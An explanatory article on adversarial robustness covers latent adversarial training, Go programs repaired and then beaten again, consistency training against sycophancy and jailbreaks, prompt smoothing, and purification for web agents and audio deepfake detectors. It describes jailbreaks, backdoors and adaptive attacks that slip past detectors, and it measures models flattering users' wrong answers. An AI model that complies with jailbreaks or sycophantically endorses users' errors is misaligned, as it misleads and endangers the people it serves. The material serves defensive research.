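A change of 8/255 per pixel almost never alters what a picture shows, so tests on images can treat the original label as still correct. Text has no equivalent small change, because a language model reads it as tokens (words or pieces of words), which an attacker can replace but can't change slightly. The number of changed tokens is also a poor guide to whether the right response has changed. Adding "not" to an instruction changes one token and reverses the right response, while a long irrelevant paragraph adds hundreds and may not affect it.

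This also makes attacks harder to compute. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, so a gradient exists, but a small step along it usually leads to numbers that match no token. An attacker has to search over whole tokens, which is slower and less reliable than PGD. A defender who uses adversarial training has the same problem, because training needs new attacks for every batch.

The outputs also differ. A tester can compare a classifier's label with the correct one, but a good reply to a prompt can take thousands of forms, so testers need people or another model to judge it. An agent acts on what it reads, so its mistake may be an action, such as ordering the wrong product. A game-playing program has to choose well many times in a row because a single bad move can lose the game.

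### Attacking the activations instead of the words

Latent adversarial training avoids the problem of discrete text by perturbing the model's activations, the numbers that its layers pass to one another. These can change by small amounts, as pixels can. If $h_\theta(x)$ stands for the activations at a chosen layer and $g_\theta$ for the rest of the network, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(g_\theta(h_\theta(x)+\delta),\, y\big)\right]$$

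This is the usual min-max objective, except that the change δ applies inside the network, after the prompt has passed through the early layers.

Suppose a model refuses a request whenever an internal danger score is above 1, and a plainly worded dangerous request scores 2. Many rewordings might lower the score to 0.5, and ordinary adversarial training would have to find each of them. Subtracting 1.5 from the score inside the network has the same effect as all of them, so one training example with this perturbation can represent a group of attacks that nobody has written yet.

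In 2024, Stephen Casper and others tested the method on image classification, text classification and text generation, using kinds of attack that were left out of training. Compared with ordinary adversarial training, it usually improved both robustness to the new attacks and performance on normal inputs. They also used it to weaken backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off, without knowing the triggers.

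Another reason to train a language model's internals is that safety training may mostly affect the first few tokens of a reply, a hypothesis cited by Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. If so, an attacker who gets the model past those tokens meets little resistance.

The weak point of latent adversarial training is the budget ε, because no rule links a distance between activations to the prompts a person could write. In the example, a prompt that lowers the score by 3 is outside a budget of 1.5. The budget may also include perturbations that match no prompt, and training against them could make the model less useful without making it safer.

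### Go programs that were repaired and beaten again

Go is a good test of repair because it has clear rules and an undisputed winner, and the best programs are far stronger than people. Researchers trained adversaries that beat KataGo, one of the strongest programs, in nearly every game. An adversary is a program that learns by playing against a fixed copy of its target and is rewarded only for winning. These adversaries were poor Go players in general. Their most reliable tactic was to get KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones, which it then failed to defend from imminent capture.

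Tom Tseng and others tried three defences in 2024:

- They tested a version of KataGo that had also trained on positions taken from this cyclic attack.
- They alternated between training a new adversary and retraining the program against it, over many rounds.
- They replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly.

Some of these defences worked well against known attacks. Tseng and others then trained new adversaries against each of the three defended programs, and the new adversaries won most of their games against each one. Most of the reliable new attacks were still variants of the cyclic attack.

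The programs had apparently learned to recognise the examples they were shown rather than the general danger to a ring of stones. The transformer result is also evidence that the weakness did not come from convolutional networks alone.

Adversarial training on images can use a new attack for every picture in every epoch, but in Go each new adversary takes a full training run, so the defender completes only a few rounds. Faster ways of finding adversaries might therefore help. But the attacker needs only one more round than the defender, and there was no sign in the experiment that the cyclic variants were running out.

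### Training a model to ignore additions to a prompt

Consistency tests can find faults without a known correct answer, and Irpan and colleagues use the same idea to repair such faults. A language model may answer a factual question correctly but change its answer when the user mentions a wrong opinion (sycophancy). It may also refuse a dangerous request but comply when the user surrounds it with manipulative text (a jailbreak). In both cases the model already behaves well on the plain prompt, so its response to that prompt can serve as the training target.

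Their first variant, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), comes from earlier work by James Chua and others. It trains the model's output:

1. The model answers a clean prompt, such as "Is the capital of Australia Sydney or Canberra?"
2. The program makes a wrapped prompt by adding a cue, such as "I think it's Sydney."
3. Training adjusts the weights so that the model gives the answer from step 1 to the wrapped prompt.

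Activation consistency training (ACT), which Irpan and colleagues introduced, trains the model's activations instead. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\left[\big\|h_{\theta,t,l}(p_{\text{wrapped}}) - h_{\theta_0,t,l}(p_{\text{clean}})\big\|^2\right]$$

Here $h_{\theta,t,l}$ is the list of activations at token $t$ and layer $l$, and $\theta_0$ are the weights before training, so the target stays fixed. The average covers only the tokens that the two prompts share at the end, because training on all positions was unstable. In the example, these are the tokens of the question if the user's opinion comes first. If the opinion comes last, the prompts may share little more than the end marker, which leaves the method fewer tokens to train on.

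A preliminary experiment suggested that matching activations could work. Irpan and colleagues copied the activations from the clean prompt into the model while it processed the wrapped one. With this change, Gemma 2 2B, a small model, avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the copying. Copying the activations from only one layer gave 65%.

The table gives the results, as percentages, for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the most capable model they trained. They trained separate copies for sycophancy and for jailbreaks.

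| Test | Before | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids the user's wrong answer | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 |
| Correct answers without a cue (MMLU) | 90.3 | 89.1 | 87.8 |
| Complies with jailbreaks (ClearHarm) | 67.8 | 2.9 | 52.2 |
| Complies with jailbreaks (WildguardTest) | 47.2 | 8.4 | 24.0 |
| Answers harmless requests (XSTest) | 89.5 | 77.9 | 81.4 |
| Answers harmless requests (WildJailbreak) | 98.1 | 73.1 | 95.2 |

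The effect on sycophancy was small for this model, and for ACT it was within the margin of error. Gemma 3 27B had more room to improve. It avoided the wrong answer 67.8% of the time before training, 79.5% after BCT and 80.1% after ACT, and both methods slightly raised its accuracy on ordinary questions. Irpan and colleagues conclude that the two variants do equally well on sycophancy, which is fair for the Gemma models but overstates ACT's performance on Gemini.

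BCT was much better at stopping jailbreaks, but it also made Gemini refuse far more harmless requests. Those requests were chosen because they look harmful, so the refusal rate in normal use would be much lower. Part of the increase in refusals comes from how Irpan and colleagues chose among training runs, since some other settings gave a smaller gain in safety and fewer needless refusals. On Gemma 3 27B, BCT cut compliance on ClearHarm from 76.4% to 11.0%, while the share of harmless WildJailbreak requests the model answered fell only from 97.1% to 89.4%.

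The two variants seem to work differently. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B against sycophancy with BCT, the activations for the clean and wrapped prompts moved further apart, although the outputs became more alike. Combining the variants on Gemini gave about the same results as BCT alone.

Using the model's own answers as targets also avoids training it on an older model's output. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini against sycophancy with answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo, its accuracy on ordinary questions dropped from 90.3% to 66.4%. The jailbreak results are less clear. After training on refusals and answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash, jailbreaks succeeded 11.2% of the time on ClearHarm, more often than after BCT, but the model also refused fewer harmless requests, answering 87.5% of those in WildJailbreak.

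Consistency training can only spread behaviour the model already has. If the model complies with a dangerous request when asked plainly, the training teaches it to comply with the wrapped version too. Irpan and colleagues therefore kept only pairs in which the model refused the clean prompt and complied with the wrapped one, which left 830 to 1,330 pairs per model.

The jailbreak tests used ready-made prompts, including kinds of jailbreak absent from the training data. Nobody searched for new prompts that would defeat the trained models. The drop from 67.8% to 2.9% therefore resembles the early results for image detectors, which also looked strong against fixed attacks. The Go experiment is a reason to expect that a new search would find more prompts that work.

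### Rewording and corrupting prompts

The closest equivalent of an image purifier is a paraphraser, a language model that rewrites each prompt before the main model receives it. Some attack prompts contain odd strings of characters found by automated search, and rewriting rarely preserves them. But a paraphraser is supposed to keep the meaning, so it will also keep a manipulation that works through meaning. It can also spoil normal requests. If a user asks for help finding the spelling mistakes in a paragraph, a paraphraser may correct them before the main model receives the text.

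Neel Jain and others tested paraphrasing and several other simple defences in 2023. They found that adaptive attacks were harder to carry out on text than on images, because the search methods for text were weak and took a lot of computation. They left open whether such defences are stronger for text or whether attackers lacked good tools. Gradient masking in image classifiers raised the same question, and the attacks there usually turned out to have been too weak.

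Smoothing a prompt follows the idea of randomized smoothing. SmoothLLM, which Alexander Robey and others proposed in 2023, makes several copies of a prompt, changes some characters in each at random, and returns a response that agrees with the majority on whether to comply. Suppose an attack fails if any of 20 particular characters changes, and each character changes with a probability of 10%. The attack then works on a given copy with probability

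$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$$

and the chance that it works on at least six of ten copies is only about 0.04%. An attack written in ordinary sentences is different, because a model can usually still read a sentence with a few wrong letters. Each prompt also takes ten times as much computation, and a single changed character can matter to an honest user, for instance if it turns a dose of 15 mg into 75 mg.

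### Purifying the pages an agent reads

Agents that read web pages as images can be attacked through pixels, as image classifiers can, and strangers can edit the pages they read. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, built web-shop pages with five product photos each and asked an agent running on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that takes images and text, to choose a named product. The attacker altered the photo of one wrong product, by up to 64/255 per pixel, to make the agent choose it. Changes this large are visible, but two people who checked the altered photos still recognised the products. Without a defence, the attack succeeded on 43 of 60 pages.

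The defences compared were JPEG compression, added noise and several diffusion purifiers. One purifier adds the same amount of noise everywhere, while Divide-and-Conquer adds more to the parts of the page that the model attends to most. SSNI and DiffCAP choose the amount of noise for each input. The adaptive attacker knew the defence and optimised the photo through it, using exact gradients for the diffusion purifiers. The table gives the agent's accuracy under attack, in per cent, and the accuracy each defence lost on clean pages, in percentage points.

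| Defence | Loss on clean pages | Attacker unaware of defence | Adaptive attack | Attacked pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 3.0 | 40.0 | 8.3 | 60 |
| Added noise | 3.4 | 39.6 | 12.1 | 60 |
| Diffusion, fixed noise | 4.0 | 85.0 | 50.8 | 60 |
| Divide-and-Conquer | 3.0 | 87.5 | 57.5 | 60 |
| Divide-and-Conquer, more noise | 5.3 | 89.2 | 80.8 | 60 |
| SSNI | 2.5 | 45.0 | 30.0 | 20 |
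| DiffCAP | 1.0 | 25.0 | 10.0 | 20 |

JPEG compression and added noise gave little protection to begin with and lost most of it. The fixed-noise and Divide-and-Conquer purifiers kept more than half of theirs, which is better than expected from past results with image purifiers.

These figures may still be too high. Lin and colleagues extended the attack on 20 pages from 60 steps to 180 and added a restart, which lowered accuracy with the fixed-noise purifier from 95.0% to 80.0%. The first attack must have mostly failed on those pages, since accuracy over all 60 was only 50.8%. If the 20 belong to the same 60, three more errors would lower overall accuracy to about 46%. Divide-and-Conquer lost only 2.5 points in this test. Lin and colleagues did not report the longer attack for the version with more noise, so its 80.8%, the best result in the table, is also one of the least tested.

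The purifiers that estimate how much noise an input needs did poorly. A smooth, visible change to a photo looks like normal content, and SSNI's noise level hardly rose on attacked photos. A fixed noise level with the same loss on clean pages gave 75.0% accuracy against the unaware attacker, compared with 56.7% for SSNI on the same 60 pages. The attention-based mask in Divide-and-Conquer added no clear benefit either.

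Resolution mattered as much as noise. Many purifiers shrink the input to 256×256 pixels because their diffusion model was trained at that size. On photographs containing text the model had to read, shrinking the picture for a fast version of Divide-and-Conquer lowered clean accuracy by 35.7 points. Running it on overlapping tiles at full size lowered accuracy by 4.0 points. Shrinking can make text such as a price too blurred for an agent to read, even when a classifier could still recognise a dog in a picture that small.

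The agent made one choice on each page. On a real task it might read dozens of pages, and an attacker who controls several of them gets several chances. A shop can also show the same altered photo to many agents, so even a modest success rate could be profitable.

### Purifying speech before a deepfake detector

An audio deepfake detector classifies a recording as genuine or synthetic speech. An attacker can add a faint perturbation to a synthetic recording so that the detector accepts it as genuine. Purification is hard to use here because the detector relies on subtle traces of synthesis, and a purifier that makes the recording sound more natural may remove those traces along with the perturbation.

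Kayhan and Yan (2026), in *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, try to purify only the recordings that need it. Their method, DGAP, turns the recording into a spectrogram, a picture of how strong each frequency is over time, which an adapted image diffusion model can clean. It begins with a light purification and measures

$$d(v) = s(v) - s(\hat{v})$$

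where $s$ is the detector's score for "genuine", $v$ is the recording and $\hat{v}$ is the lightly purified copy. An unaltered recording should score about the same both times. If the score drops by more than a threshold, DGAP purifies the recording strongly and runs the detector on the result. Otherwise it uses the original. This combines a consistency test with a purifier, and unlike SSNI it judges the input by the detector's response instead of by how unusual the input looks.

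Kayhan and Yan report the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the detector rejects genuine speech as often as it accepts fake speech. Lower is better, and guessing gives 50%. The table shows this rate, in per cent, for two detectors under ℓ∞ PGD attacks. The quantization defence rounds the sound values.

| Defence | AASIST, attacker unaware | AASIST, adaptive | RawGAT-ST, attacker unaware | RawGAT-ST, adaptive |
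|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.92 | 64.17 | 21.04 | 23.33 |
| Quantization | 4.08 | 16.67 | 9.16 | 20.00 |
| DiffPure | 9.17 | 26.67 | 9.25 | 14.17 |
| DGAP | 4.25 | 25.00 | 4.33 | 13.33 |

(The adaptive tests used 240 recordings and the others 1,200. With no defence to adapt to, the two columns differ mainly in the recordings and the number of attack steps.)

DGAP had the best overall results when the attacker didn't know about it, and it hardly affected clean recordings. Under the adaptive attack, its error rate on AASIST rose from 4.25% to 25.00%, and rounding the sound values worked better. On RawGAT-ST, DGAP still did best, but it beat DiffPure by less than a percentage point. The attack had raised the undefended detector's error rate there to only 23.33%, so the defences are hard to compare.

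DGAP flagged over 90% of attacked recordings when the attacker was unaware of it, but only about a third when the attacker optimised against it. The adaptive attack succeeded mainly by keeping the drop in score just below the detection threshold. Carlini and Wagner defeated image detectors in much the same way.

A better attack would probably do more damage. Kayhan and Yan used BPDA, an attack that had made DiffPure look much more robust on images than it was, and ran it for only 20 steps. They acknowledge that more steps could weaken their results further. Speed is another obstacle. The light purification alone takes six to nine seconds per recording, and the strong one takes 24 to 45.

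### What NIST's draft covers

On 9 November 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology released a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems and defences against them, with a focus on agents. The previous edition was *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). According to the announcement (NIST, 2026), the draft classifies by type of machine learning, stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It calls AI "super intelligence", a term that federal agencies have had to use since an executive order in September 2026 (Biometric Update, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*). NIST promises methods for mitigating attacks and managing their consequences, but the announcement does not assess adversarial training, consistency training or purification. NIST is taking comments until 18 December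 2026.

In separate guidance on agents from October 2026, NIST says that "guardrails alone are insufficient". According to Biometric Update, it recommends giving an agent as little access as possible, for a limited time, and involving a person when more is at stake. Such restrictions don't make the model harder to fool, but requiring approval for every order above a set price would limit how much a shopping agent could lose to an altered photo, even if the purifier failed to remove the perturbation.
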